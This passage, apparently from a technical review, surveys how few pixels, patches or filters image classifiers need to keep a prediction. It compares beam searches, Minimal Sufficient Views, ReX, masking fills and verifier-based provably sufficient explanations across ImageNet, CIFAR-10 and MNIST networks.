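Each round takes 45 runs of the network at width 3 and 225 at width 15. The search only adds patches, so a region may still contain an early patch that later ones have made unnecessary. The region sizes it finds are therefore upper bounds on the minimum, like those from most other searches.

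For VGG, about 80% of the images had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, about 20% of the picture's area. The remaining images needed between 11 patches and all 49. With the heatmap methods Grad-CAM and I-GOS instead of the search, ten patches were enough for only about half of the images, so a weaker method would have made the network seem to need much more of each picture. The original paper reports a sample of all 50,000 validation images, but *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a summary by the same group at Oregon State University, reports 5,000.

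### How many separate regions an image has

With the widest beam, Shitole and colleagues found an average of 1.87 different sufficient regions per image when no two could share a patch, and 4.51 when any two could share one. These averages are hard to reconcile with another of their tables, where 79% of images have exactly one region under the stricter rule and another 18% have two to four. For the average to reach 1.87, the remaining 3% would need an average of at least 12 regions each. In the 2021 summary, about 30% of images have more than one region when two regions may share a patch, which is closer to the second table. On the present evidence, many images have several regions that each keep 90% of the confidence, but most do not.

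The team displayed the regions as a structured attention graph. Each graph has up to three sufficient regions with little overlap at the top and, below each one, the regions that remain after removing one patch, then two. Every region is shown with the network's confidence. One graph shows why VGG labelled a picture of a seashore "shopping cart". The picture includes a fence that resembles a cart. The fence alone gave a confidence of 52%, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%.

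Such graphs helped people predict the network's behaviour. Sixty students each answered ten questions about which of two partly masked pictures would get the higher confidence. Those who saw the graphs answered 8.6 correctly on average. Those who saw a single heatmap did little better than the 5 expected from guessing, averaging 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM.

A 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to separate a cat's eye from its ear in many photographs. In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) let the shape of the regions adapt to the image. They define a view as a set of pixels, and call it minimal sufficient if it keeps the original label and is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single pixel changes the label. An image's Minimal Sufficient Views are a collection of such views that share no pixels, chosen so that the network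 can't predict the class from the remaining pixels. One image can have several such collections.

Finding exact views is expensive, so Kawano and colleagues estimate them greedily.

1. Split the available pixels into 16 groups, each made of neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
2. Mask each group on its own, and pick the one whose loss changes the class's score least.
3. If the network still predicts the class without that group, discard it, split the remaining pixels into 16 new groups, and go back to the second step. If not, stop. The pixels that remain, including that group, form a view.
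4. Set the view aside. If the rest of the image still gets the original class, search it for another view in the same way.

The groups become smaller as the search goes on, because the remaining pixels are always divided into 16 groups. The fill is the average pixel value of the training data. The fourth step resembles the collecting stage of SIS, but it checks whether the label stays the same instead of using a confidence threshold.

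The greedy search masks whichever group changes the predicted class's score least, and stops the first time this changes the prediction. Masking a different group might reduce that class's lead over rival classes less and leave the prediction unchanged, so the search can stop with a larger view than necessary. Kawano and colleagues' claim that removing any one of the final groups would change the prediction therefore does not strictly follow.

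When ResNet-101 classified one photograph as "Egyptian cat", the search found six views, including an ear, the stripes on the body, and an eye with some of the stripes on the face. With all six views masked, the network predicted a kind of butterfly. Similar views turned up in different photographs that the network placed in the same class, although the search treats each image separately. Pictures labelled "ladybug", for instance, had views containing black dots on red. Other views were spurious, such as patches of background alone that the network still labelled "leaf beetle".

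The number of views depends on the settings. The same cat photograph has six views when the program uses 16 groups of pixels, but three when it uses 8. If the program groups pixels by position and ignores colour, it finds eight views with 16 groups and seven with 8. Kawano and colleagues therefore advise caution about the views of any single image and place more weight on averages.

### Views and accuracy

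They ran the search, which never uses the true label, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-101, and sorted the images by number of views. The network correctly classified 53.8% of the images with one view, 80.8% of those with two, 86.5% of those with three, and 93.7% of those with ten or more. More than half of the rise in accuracy comes between one view and two.

The relationship also holds between networks. Kawano and colleagues computed the average number of views on 1,000 random validation images for pretrained networks ranging from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to transformers such as ViT and Swin. The rank correlation between this average and accuracy was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order. Average confidence and two other common measures of certainty had lower correlations. On ImageNet-C, a set of 75 test sets with blur,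 noise and other distortions, the correlation was 0.92, but only two networks were tested, ResNet-50 and ViT.

One practical use is choosing between networks without labelled images. Networks tend to be overconfident about images they trained on, but the average number of views changed much less between training and validation images. The revised version, published in a journal in 2025 as *Minimal Sufficient Views*, makes this a central result and concludes that networks that base their predictions on more evidence generalise better.

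The correlation does not establish that conclusion, because some images are easier than others. Many of the one-view images that ResNet-101 labelled "pizza" were pizzas without tomato sauce or toppings, or were not pizzas at all. When an image clearly shows a typical pizza, the network scores "pizza" far above the other classes, so the label stays the same under more masking and the search finds more views. The large difference in scores also makes the prediction more likely to be right, whether or not the network combines evidence from several views.

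Training may be a common cause that explains part of the correlation across networks. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, applied the grid search to several versions of ResNet50. An older version had 6.8 sufficient regions per image on average, while three versions trained with modern data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, had between 9.5 and 11.0. Augmentation usually improves accuracy and may also make a network more tolerant of damaged pictures. Either effect could produce part of the correlation.

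### Minimal pixel sets in fifteen networks

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) has the widest comparison of region sizes. It uses ReX, a program that treats the network as a black box and estimates each pixel's responsibility, which is how much the pixel causes the network's prediction.

ReX first divides an image into four rectangular parts at random. It masks them in every combination, records which combinations keep the original class, and uses the results to assign responsibility to each part. It then divides the parts in successful combinations into smaller ones and tests those too. It repeats this process for 20 rounds, each from a new random division, to build a responsibility map of the whole image. It then starts from a blank image and restores pixels in order of responsibility until the network predicts the original class again.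 The restored pixels are the minimal pixel set, which is only approximately minimal.

Kelly and colleagues object to the 90% threshold in the grid search because a region can reach it without being classified as the original class. If the network gives the original class a probability of 0.3 on the whole image, a region needs only 0.27 to pass, and another class may score higher. This can happen only when the network's confidence in the whole image is low. If that probability is above about 0.56, any region that passes gives the original class more than half of the total probability, so no other class can score higher. The ReX test guarantees that the region gets the original class, but with a thousand classes, the probability of that class can be very low.

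The study tested three networks from each of five families on 1,000 ImageNet images, half from the validation set and half from the test set. Inception, ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet that borrows design choices from transformers. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and EVA is a ViT pretrained with a method that suits very large models. The table averages the three networks of each family. Accuracy and the split into correct and incorrect predictions were measured only on the 500 validation images, because the test images have no public labels.

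| Family | Mean set (% of image) | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy of the three networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 6.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 89.0–89.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6.5 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 88.0–89.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 87.2–90.0 |
| ResNet | 14.0 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 82.8–84.2 |
| Inception | 24.0 | 23.4 | 26.6 | 80.0–84.0 |

Kelly and colleagues tested whether the families differ with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks and so does not require normally distributed sizes. The statistic was 1,176 with four degrees of freedom, far larger than chance would explain. Within families, they used the Friedman test, which compares networks on the same images, and found differences in every family except Inception. They also found differences between families on 50 images from another dataset, Caltech-256.

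The search method also has a large effect on these sizes. Inception v3 needed 23.9% of the image with ReX, but only 9.14% when Carter and colleagues searched with gradients, even though their test was stricter and required a probability of 0.9. ReX builds its map from rectangles and tends to restore whole areas, while the gradient search can keep scattered pixels. The photographs and trained weights also differed.

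The sets also lie in different places. For the most accurate network in each family, Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets A and B with the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which equals 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share nothing. On images that all five networks classified correctly, the average ranged from 0.14 for EVA and Inception to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT. In a photograph of a pinwheel, only one pair of sets had any pixels in common.

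Differences in set size explain part of the low overlap. EVA Giant's sets average about 5% of the image and Inception V4's about 22%, so even if every EVA set lay inside the matching Inception set, the coefficient would be only about 0.38. Random placement would give about 0.08. EVA's and ConvNeXt's sets are similar in size, and their average coefficient was 0.29, where random placement would give about 0.06 and complete nesting 0.90. The sets from these two networks therefore overlap much more than chance would predict, though some of this overlap could arise because most photographs have objects near the centre.

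A second measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the greatest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in the other. Inception V4's sets were farthest from those of the other models, with a distance of 139 to both EVA and ConvNeXt. ViT and ResNet were closest together, at 79. ConvNeXt and EVA stand out for their small sets, and Inception for both the size and position of its sets.

### Why ConvNeXt and EVA need so little

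Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting in large networks. EVA Giant, which has about a billion parameters, needed only 5.4% of the image. But overfitting usually causes poor accuracy on new images, and these six networks classified about 88% to 89% of the validation images correctly, well ahead of the ResNets and Inceptions. They could still rely on patterns that hold only within ImageNet, like the networks that Carter and colleagues studied, but small sets alone do not show that they do.

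Kelly and colleagues also point out that a nearly blank image is unlike anything in ordinary training, and that a network with small sufficient sets handles such images well. Pretraining may explain why EVA and ConvNeXt handle them best. EVA and ConvNeXt V2 (the ConvNeXt version in this study) were pretrained to predict the missing content of images with a large part masked, which is similar to the ReX test. No one has yet compared otherwise identical networks with and without this pretraining, so the explanation is untested.

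ConvNeXt was also an outlier in the study by Jiang and colleagues, for a different reason. They ran the grid search at width 5 on 5,000 ImageNet images and 13 smaller networks of similar accuracy, using a blurred copy of the photograph as the fill. They kept the 90% threshold, then removed patches from each sufficient region one at a time and counted the partial regions that still gave at least half of the full-image confidence. The table shows a selection of the results.

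| Network | Type | Sufficient regions per image | Patches per region | Partial regions with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | convolutional, older training | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | convolutional, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | convolutional, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional, transformer-like design | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
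| Swin-T | transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

The regions in this table can overlap, so counting them does not count separate pieces of evidence, as counting Kawano's views does. Jiang and colleagues distinguish disjunctive from compositional behaviour. A disjunctive network is confident when given any one of several small regions, and loses confidence quickly when a patch of that region is removed. A compositional network adds up evidence from many patches, so losing one lowers its confidence only slightly. Most convolutional networks and the distilled transformers are closer to disjunctive, and the other transformers are closer to compositional. ConvNeXt-T has both small regions and a very large number of partial ones.

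The averages in the last column probably depend mostly on a minority of images. A region of six patches has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, while a region of thirteen has 8,190, so a few images with large regions can outweigh hundreds with small ones.

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, changing one design element after another. Restricting how far each layer reaches across the image cut the number of partial regions by about 40%. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation then cut it by almost another 80%, to 673 for ConvNeXt-T and 943 for Swin-T. Accuracy stayed almost the same throughout. Batch normalisation rescales the activations in each channel separately, while layer normalisation rescales all the channels together. In the ConvNeXt variants with batch normalisation, a few channels had much larger activations than the rest. Jiang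 and colleagues suspect that these channels dominate the prediction, which would explain why removing a patch lowers confidence so much.

The two comparisons disagree about transformers. In the grid search, ordinary transformers need larger regions than most convolutional networks, but with ReX the ViTs have smaller sets than the ResNets and Inceptions. The networks and fills differ, but the difference between testing confidence and testing the predicted label could produce this reversal by itself. A compositional network may need eight patches to keep 90% of its confidence but only three or four to predict the right class, because its confidence declines slowly. A disjunctive network may need six patches to keep 90% and lose the class at five. The disjunctive network then has the smaller count under the confidence test, and the compositional network has the smaller count under the label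 test. A ranking of architectures by sufficient area should therefore state which test it uses.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the regions that matter to one network are useful to another. They made a heatmap with one network, restored the image in the order given by the heatmap, and recorded a second network's confidence. Heatmaps from the older convolutional networks worked well for every type of network, but the older networks did much worse with heatmaps from ConvNeXt. Regions of a bakery photograph chosen for Swin-T, for example, gave a confidence of 0.83 in Swin-T and 0.89 in the distilled DeiT-S, but only 0.14 in ConvNeXt-T and 0.08 in VGG19. Regions generally transfer between networks better than the sparse CIFAR-10 pixels did, perhaps because a connected region contains a recognisable part of the object.

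### Misclassified images

All fifteen networks in the ReX study had larger sufficient sets for validation images they misclassified. The difference ranged from 1.1 percentage points of the image area for one of the ViTs to 5.1 for one of the ResNets. The estimate from a statistical model that allowed for differences between networks was 2.6 points (standard error 0.4). On Caltech-256 the estimate was 3.3 points, but that sample contains only about 37 errors across all fifteen networks. Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where misclassified images had smaller sufficient pixel subsets.

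The two studies differ in four ways at once.

| | ReX study | CIFAR-10 pixel study |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 32 by 32 pictures, ten classes |
| Criterion | original class still comes first | probability reaches a fixed threshold |
| Images included | all | only those whose full-image confidence reaches the threshold |
| Search | rectangles, then pixels ranked by responsibility | backward selection, one pixel at a time |

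The criterion offers a simple explanation for the ImageNet result. When a network is wrong, the predicted class often scores only slightly higher than the next one, so masking a little more changes the prediction and the set has to be larger. The results of Kawano and colleagues support this indirectly. They used the same criterion with a different search and found that errors were far more common among images with only one view, but they counted views and did not report sizes.

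Noisy labels may add to the effect. For example, two ConvNeXt networks classified an ImageNet photograph labelled "home theater" as "television". Both descriptions are reasonable, but the prediction counts as an error. In such an image the two classes have similar scores, so more pixels are needed to keep either one ahead. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels could affect this part of their analysis.

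Narrow leads cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, and excluding the least confident errors weakens that result but does not reverse it. Carter and colleagues suggest that the cause is small spurious patterns. If so, their search is well suited to finding them, because it can combine isolated pixels from anywhere in the image. ReX could easily miss such patterns because it masks whole rectangles first.

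Differences between classes might also be responsible. Some classes need far fewer pixels than others to reach the threshold. A network will probably assign these classes to the wrong images more often, so errors would be concentrated in classes with small subsets. Comparing correct and incorrect predictions within each predicted class would test this.

Narrow leads probably explain the larger sets on ImageNet, but it is unclear whether the dataset or the search reversed the result on CIFAR-10. Running both searches on the same images, with correct and incorrect predictions matched for confidence, would separate their effects. Kelly and colleagues propose using set size to check individual predictions, but concede that its practical value may be limited. The 2.6-point difference is small compared with the gap of almost 18 points between EVA and Inception.

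### Small regions and spread-out evidence

A small region can be sufficient for a class even when the evidence for that class is spread across the image. In the cat photograph, each of the six views is enough for "Egyptian cat", and they come from different parts of the animal. The search continues only while the rest of the image still gets the original class, so the classifier still gave that label with the first five views all removed, and none of those five was necessary.

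If an image has many sufficient regions that don't overlap, at least one of them must be small. Together, q such regions cover at most the whole image, so the smallest covers at most 1/q of it. With six regions, for example, the smallest covers at most a sixth of the image.

An image with only one small view can give the same count, but its evidence is all in one place, so masking that view changes the prediction. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to mask the sufficient region, keep everything else, and check whether the predicted label stays the same. The bound holds for any kind of feature, including hidden units, so a small sufficient group of units could also be one of many.

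## What replaces the masked pixels: blank fills, realistic fills and proofs

Every search described so far tests a subset by running the network on an image that is mostly overwritten. Keeping 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture leaves 973 of its 1,024 pixels blank. Networks never see such pictures in ordinary training, so these inputs are called out of distribution. The prediction may reflect the blanks, or the shape they form, instead of the remaining pixels. Bassan, Eliav and Gur raise this objection to all methods that look for small subsets after training, and they argue that a step-by-step search for the smallest subset can make the problem worse. One likely reason is that such a search tries many masked images and keeps the ones that happen to get the right label.

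### How blanks steer a network

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on ImageNet. They removed 16-by-16-pixel squares from photographs, one after another, and compared two networks. ResNet-50 is convolutional and needs a complete image, so they painted the removed squares black. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, turns each square into a separate list of numbers called a token and accepts any number of tokens, so they left out the tokens of the removed squares and needed no fill.

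When Jain and colleagues removed a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S still spread its predictions roughly evenly over the classes. ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions even when they removed the least important squares first. Once they had removed a quarter of the image, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the picture, while those of ViT-S were still related to the original label. They call this distortion of a model's predictions missingness bias, and they found similar results with other fills, architectures and sizes of square.

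For most classes, this bias should make sufficient subsets larger. If black squares make a network more likely to label a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", the subset for "flatworm" needs enough pixels to overcome that effect. The bias is therefore only a weak reason to doubt small counts, except for classes that the blanks resemble. A real crossword puzzle might keep its label with hardly any of its pixels, and whatever class a network assigns to an entirely blank image has an empty sufficient subset under the label test. Running the network on the blank image would identify that class.

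Because a search chooses which pixels to keep, it can also arrange the blanks into a shape that supports the class. To detect this, an experimenter could keep the mask and replace the surviving pixel values with those of another photograph. If the label stays the same, it comes from the mask.

Some of the bias seems easy to remove. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies a linear correction to the network's class scores without changing the network itself. This mitigated the bias in the experiments, which suggests that the evidence often survives masking and only the final scores are skewed. The paper cautions that other kinds of model may be harder to correct. Counting sufficient subsets with and without the correction would show how much the skew adds to the count.

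### Grey, blurred and realistic fills

No fill colour is neutral, so choosing another one does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tested this with LIME, a method that scores image regions by masking and unmasking them. They ran it with eight fill colours and compared the regions it ranked as most important. For ResNet-50, the rankings from two colours agreed barely more than random rankings would.

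In their grid search, Jiang and colleagues filled the masked pixels with a blurred copy of the photograph, which looks less artificial than black squares. But blurring masks the pixels only partly, because it keeps the colours and the coarse layout. A network could recognise a meadow or a beach from the blurred part alone, and the sufficient subset would then seem smaller than it is.

Inpainting has a similar weakness. A second model fills the gap with realistic content based on the surrounding pixels. If the surviving patch shows part of a zebra, the model may well fill in the rest. The classifier then receives an image of a complete animal, and the count depends on what the inpainting model has learned about zebras as well as on what the classifier needs. This is sometimes acceptable, because the two kinds of fill test different things. A realistic fill tests whether the kept pixels make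 the class likely, given how photographs usually look, while a blank fill tests whether the network can do without the other pixels. The two tests can give very different results.

The size of the effect is clearest on MNIST. Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained networks that output a sufficient subset along with each prediction. During training, the network classifies an image, selects pixels to keep, and then classifies a second version in which a fill replaces the other pixels. The training penalises it for wrong predictions, for changing its label on the second version, and for keeping many pixels. Since the network trains on its own masked images, such images now resemble its training data. The table shows the results for three fills.

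| Fill for the other pixels | Mean subset (% of image) | Pixels of 784 | Images that keep their label (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.69 | 186 | 96.5 | −1.26 |
| Random values | 0.65 | 5 | 99.1 | +0.36 |
| Worst values found within 0.12 of the original | 1.42 | 11 | 99.3 | +0.15 |

The count is about 36 times as large with the black fill as with the random fill. Bassan, Eliav and Gur suggest that a constant fill biases the network more strongly towards unfamiliar images. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each row comes from a separately trained network and the penalty on subset size was tuned. The five-pixel result also needs care, because the network that chooses the pixels also learns to classify from them, and may use them as its own code for the class rather than as part of the digit.

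### Retraining, and what a mask gives away

To make masked images familiar, Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on images with a random half of the squares removed. ResNet-50 then kept its predictions much better as squares disappeared, while ViT-S behaved almost as before. The original ResNet-50 therefore made mistakes largely because it had not been trained on images with blanks. This fits the very large gain that Carter and colleagues found when they retrained networks on random pixels.

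Input dropout, which Carter and colleagues also tried, is a milder form of the same remedy. It leaves about 819 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels, so the network is trained on pictures with some blank pixels, but far fewer than in a picture with only 51 pixels left.

When the masks depend on the image, retraining creates a new problem because the network can learn from the shape of the mask. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks as important, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the heatmap marks exactly the pixels of a cat, removing them leaves a cat-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to classify that shape as "cat". Accuracy then stays high, and the removed pixels look unimportant although they contained the whole animal. When an experimenter keeps the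 important pixels and removes the rest, the same leak makes a few pixels seem more informative than they are.

A mask can carry far more information than such a leak requires. There are about 2²⁸⁸ ways to keep 51 pixels out of 1,024, so the choice of pixels can encode up to about 288 bits, while naming one of ten classes takes less than four. The same kind of leak may also have helped the networks that Carter and colleagues retrained on chosen pixels. Random masks avoid the leak, but according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), scattered removal can disturb a network's predictions more than orderly removal does, because the scatter itself adds a pattern.

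The safest approach is probably to train the network on randomly masked images and then search for subsets with the weights fixed, but the resulting feature count applies only to the retrained network.

### Requiring every fill to work

The strictest kind of test avoids having to choose a fill, because the label must survive every fill within a stated range. Researchers call a subset that passes this test an abductive explanation, a term from logic, or a provably sufficient explanation. Let f(x) be the class that the network gives the image x. A subset S of the pixels is provably sufficient for a range ε if

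$$f(x_S;\ z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ at every pixel } i \notin S.$$

On the usual scale, pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. With ε = 0.01, each pixel outside S may independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.01.

There are infinitely many possible fills, so they cannot all be tested one by one. A neural network verifier instead computes bounds that the class scores are guaranteed to stay within, whatever the fill. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs. The second and third are fixed at 1, and the first can vary between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. The verifier carries such bounds through to the output, where the predicted class scores between 46 and 55 and its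 rival between 15 and 22. The predicted class therefore scores higher for every value of the first input, which proves that the two fixed inputs are sufficient.

A simple loop turns the verifier into a search.

1. Start with S containing all the pixels.
2. Take the next pixel and ask the verifier whether S would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, free the pixel by removing it from S. If not, keep it.
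4. Repeat the second and third steps until every pixel has had one turn.

Unlike the searches with a fixed fill, this loop needs only one pass to reach a minimal subset. Adding a pixel to a provably sufficient subset cannot make it insufficient, because fixing one more pixel only reduces the number of fills that have to work. Suppose the loop kept pixel i because the current subset S was insufficient without it. The final subset is contained in S, so it must also be insufficient without i. This holds for every pixel in the final subset, so removing one or more of them always leaves an insufficient subset. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) state in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, a 1-minimal subset is always minimal if adding elements never destroys sufficiency.

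The minimal subset the loop finds may not be the smallest, and it depends on the order of testing, as in the four-unit example. In one MNIST experiment by Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, subsets averaged 153 pixels when the loop began with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive, and 231 when it tested them in their natural order. Finding the smallest subset could take an exponential number of verifier calls. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) avoid this for a type of network that, unlike ordinary image classifiers, processes each feature separately and adds up the results. Because the features' contributions don't interact, the program can rank the features and find the smallest subset with far fewer calls.

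### Subset sizes and running times

Verification is slow, and recent work has mostly been about speeding it up. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge similar hidden units to make a much smaller network, whose bounds are guaranteed to contain the original network's scores. If a proof on the small network shows that a pixel can be freed, it also holds for the original. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and repeats the check. This cut the average time on MNIST from 208 to 122 seconds per image. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once by using the bounds to estimate how much harm each pixel could do and adding up these estimates.

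In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) reuse partial proofs from one pixel to the next. Of the three groups, they handled the largest networks, with about 230,000 units whose on or off state the verifier has to consider. The table gives selected results. GTSRB is a collection of traffic sign photographs, here 32 by 32 pixels.

| Study | Dataset | Network | Range ε | Mean subset | Time per image |
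|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan, Elboher and colleagues | MNIST | fully connected, layers of 200 units | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | limit of 100 s |
| Bassan, Elboher and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | small convolutional | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | limit of 1,000 s |
| Bassan, Elboher and colleagues | GTSRB | small convolutional | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 | limit of 10,000 s |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | MNIST | two hidden layers of 10 units | 0.05 | 224 of 784 | 14 s |
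| Boumazouza and colleagues | MNIST | small convolutional | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST | two hidden layers of 10 units | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 21 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST | two hidden layers of 50 units | 0.2 | 83 of 784 | 48 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST | convolutional, 3 layers | 0.25 | 248 of 784 | 45 min |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST | convolutional, 7 layers | 0.25 | 452 of 784 | 4 h |

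The last two rows are averages over only ten and three images, respectively. They are also loose upper bounds, because the verifier had 60 seconds per call and the program kept the pixel whenever time ran out. For the seven-layer network, the verifier found no example in which changing one of the 452 pixels, along with those already freed, altered the label. A second version of the search also lets undecided pixels vary, which makes label changes easier to find. It returned 457 pixels and found a fill that changed the label for 207 of them.

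The number of pixels needed depends on training as well as network size. Two rows describe networks with two hidden layers of ten units, yet the one tested with the wider range needs 71 pixels and the other 224. De Palma and colleagues trained the first with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which may have left many pixels with almost no influence. Boumazouza and colleagues also left out images whose label stayed the same under changes to all the pixels at once. The empty subset is provably sufficient for such images, so including them would have lowered the average.

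With ε = 0.01, a freed pixel moves by less than three of the 255 steps between black and white, so it still carries nearly all the information it did before. The empty subset therefore doesn't show that the network needs no pixels to recognise the digit. With a range this small, the count measures how well the network resists small, hostile changes to the pixels, and it rises steeply as the changes grow. In the MNIST network of Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, widening the range from 0.007 to 0.012 raised the average subset size from 59 pixels to 219.

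These figures are therefore not comparable with the 18 pixels that SIS needed on MNIST, and the gap doesn't show that blank fills underestimate the true number by a factor of ten or more. A proof covers a blank fill only if its range includes the fill value. For a white pixel's range to include black, ε would have to be 1, and then the smallest subset for the black fill could be no larger than the smallest provable one. The widest range in the table is 0.25, which can only turn white into light grey. At these ranges, a subset that passes one test may fail the other.

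A legitimate comparison is to run a verifier on the SIS subsets themselves. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues did this for 100 images from each dataset, using the ranges in the table. They could confirm sufficiency for 22% of the SIS subsets on MNIST, 6% on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. Apparently, many subsets that keep the label when the other pixels are blank lose it when those pixels change very slightly.

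Bassan, Eliav and Gur had obtained a far more favourable result on MNIST. They attacked the other pixels with changes of up to 0.12, and 98% of the SIS subsets kept their label. They used different networks and a different kind of test. An attack can overstate sufficiency because it may miss a fill that changes the label, whereas a verifier with loose bounds can understate it because it may fail to prove that a sufficient subset is sufficient.

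### Why ImageNet is out of reach

CIFAR-10 is already difficult. When Boumazouza and colleagues tested a small residual network on it with ε = 2/255, exact verification ran out of time or memory. Their faster method finished, and one stage of it freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels per image in about 32 minutes, but they report only 241 for the complete procedure. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the later stage should only free more pixels. By either figure, the method had to keep more than half of the pixels. De Palma and colleagues needed about seven hours per image for their largest CIFAR-10 network.

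The basic loop would take much longer on ImageNet because it calls the verifier once per pixel. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) shows that the running time of VeriX, a standard program of this kind, increases as MNIST images grow from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. The seven-layer network took four hours for 784 pixels, so at the same rate the photograph would take more than ten days, even if no single call became harder.

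But each call would become much harder. The first layer of ResNet-50 alone produces 802,816 values, over three times as many as the entire largest network in the table. The bounds also loosen with every layer, until the verifier can prove almost nothing. On the small residual network, a single round of bounds freed between five and six pixels.

Newer work reduces the computation needed but does not remove the obstacle. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses the fact that successive verifier calls differ only in which pixels are fixed. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) fix some hidden units in the state they have for the given image, which simplifies the proof and lets the method handle deeper networks. Their image experiments still use MNIST and GTSRB. *Concept-Based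 Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) masks human-readable concepts instead of pixels, so its results are not pixel counts.

The nearest equivalent for ImageNet uses attacks instead of proofs. The self-explaining ResNet50 of Bassan, Eliav and Gur kept an average of 0.46% of the image, or about 231 pixels. For 81% of these subsets, an attack on the remaining pixels failed to change the prediction. Making the network self-explaining lowered its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and the test used selected images with a white background.

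## Filters needed to recognise each object class in AlexNet

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik made the first direct count of the filters needed to recognise a class. They used AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and looked for the subset of filters each class needs, mainly in the last convolutional layer, conv-5.

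Conv-5 has 256 filters, each of which produces a value at 36 positions. Agrawal and colleagues kept only the largest value from each filter, which reduced each picture to 256 numbers and lowered accuracy only slightly. The pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around objects of 20 classes. The team compared a pre-trained AlexNet, trained only on ImageNet, with a fine-tuned one, trained further on PASCAL.

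### Looking for grandmother-cell filters

Agrawal and colleagues define a grandmother-cell filter for cats as one that responds strongly to all cats and to nothing else. A filter whose ten strongest responses are all to pictures of cats may not meet this definition, because it may hardly respond to other cats. They therefore treated each filter as a classifier, ranking all the boxes by the filter's response and considering every possible cut-off. Precision is the share of boxes above the cut-off that contain cats, and recall is the share of all cats that lie above it. Average precision combines the two over all cut-offs, and equals 1 if every cat ranks above everything else.

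For most classes, even the five best filters lost precision quickly as recall rose. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had filters resembling grandmother cells.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) later applied stricter tests to 233 conv-5 filters and about 5,000 fully connected units in an AlexNet trained on the thousand ImageNet classes, and found no object detectors. Even the most selective filters and units missed many members of their preferred class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. They also explain why others had reported object detectors. A common measure is the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class, which ignores the class members that the unit misses.

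### How many filters each class needs

To count filters, Agrawal and colleagues repeated the following procedure for each class.

1. Train a linear classifier to recognise the class from all 256 numbers. This gives every filter a weight.
2. Rank the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
3. Keep the top k filters, train a new linear classifier on them alone, and measure its average precision.
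4. Repeat the third step for 17 values of k between 1 and 256.

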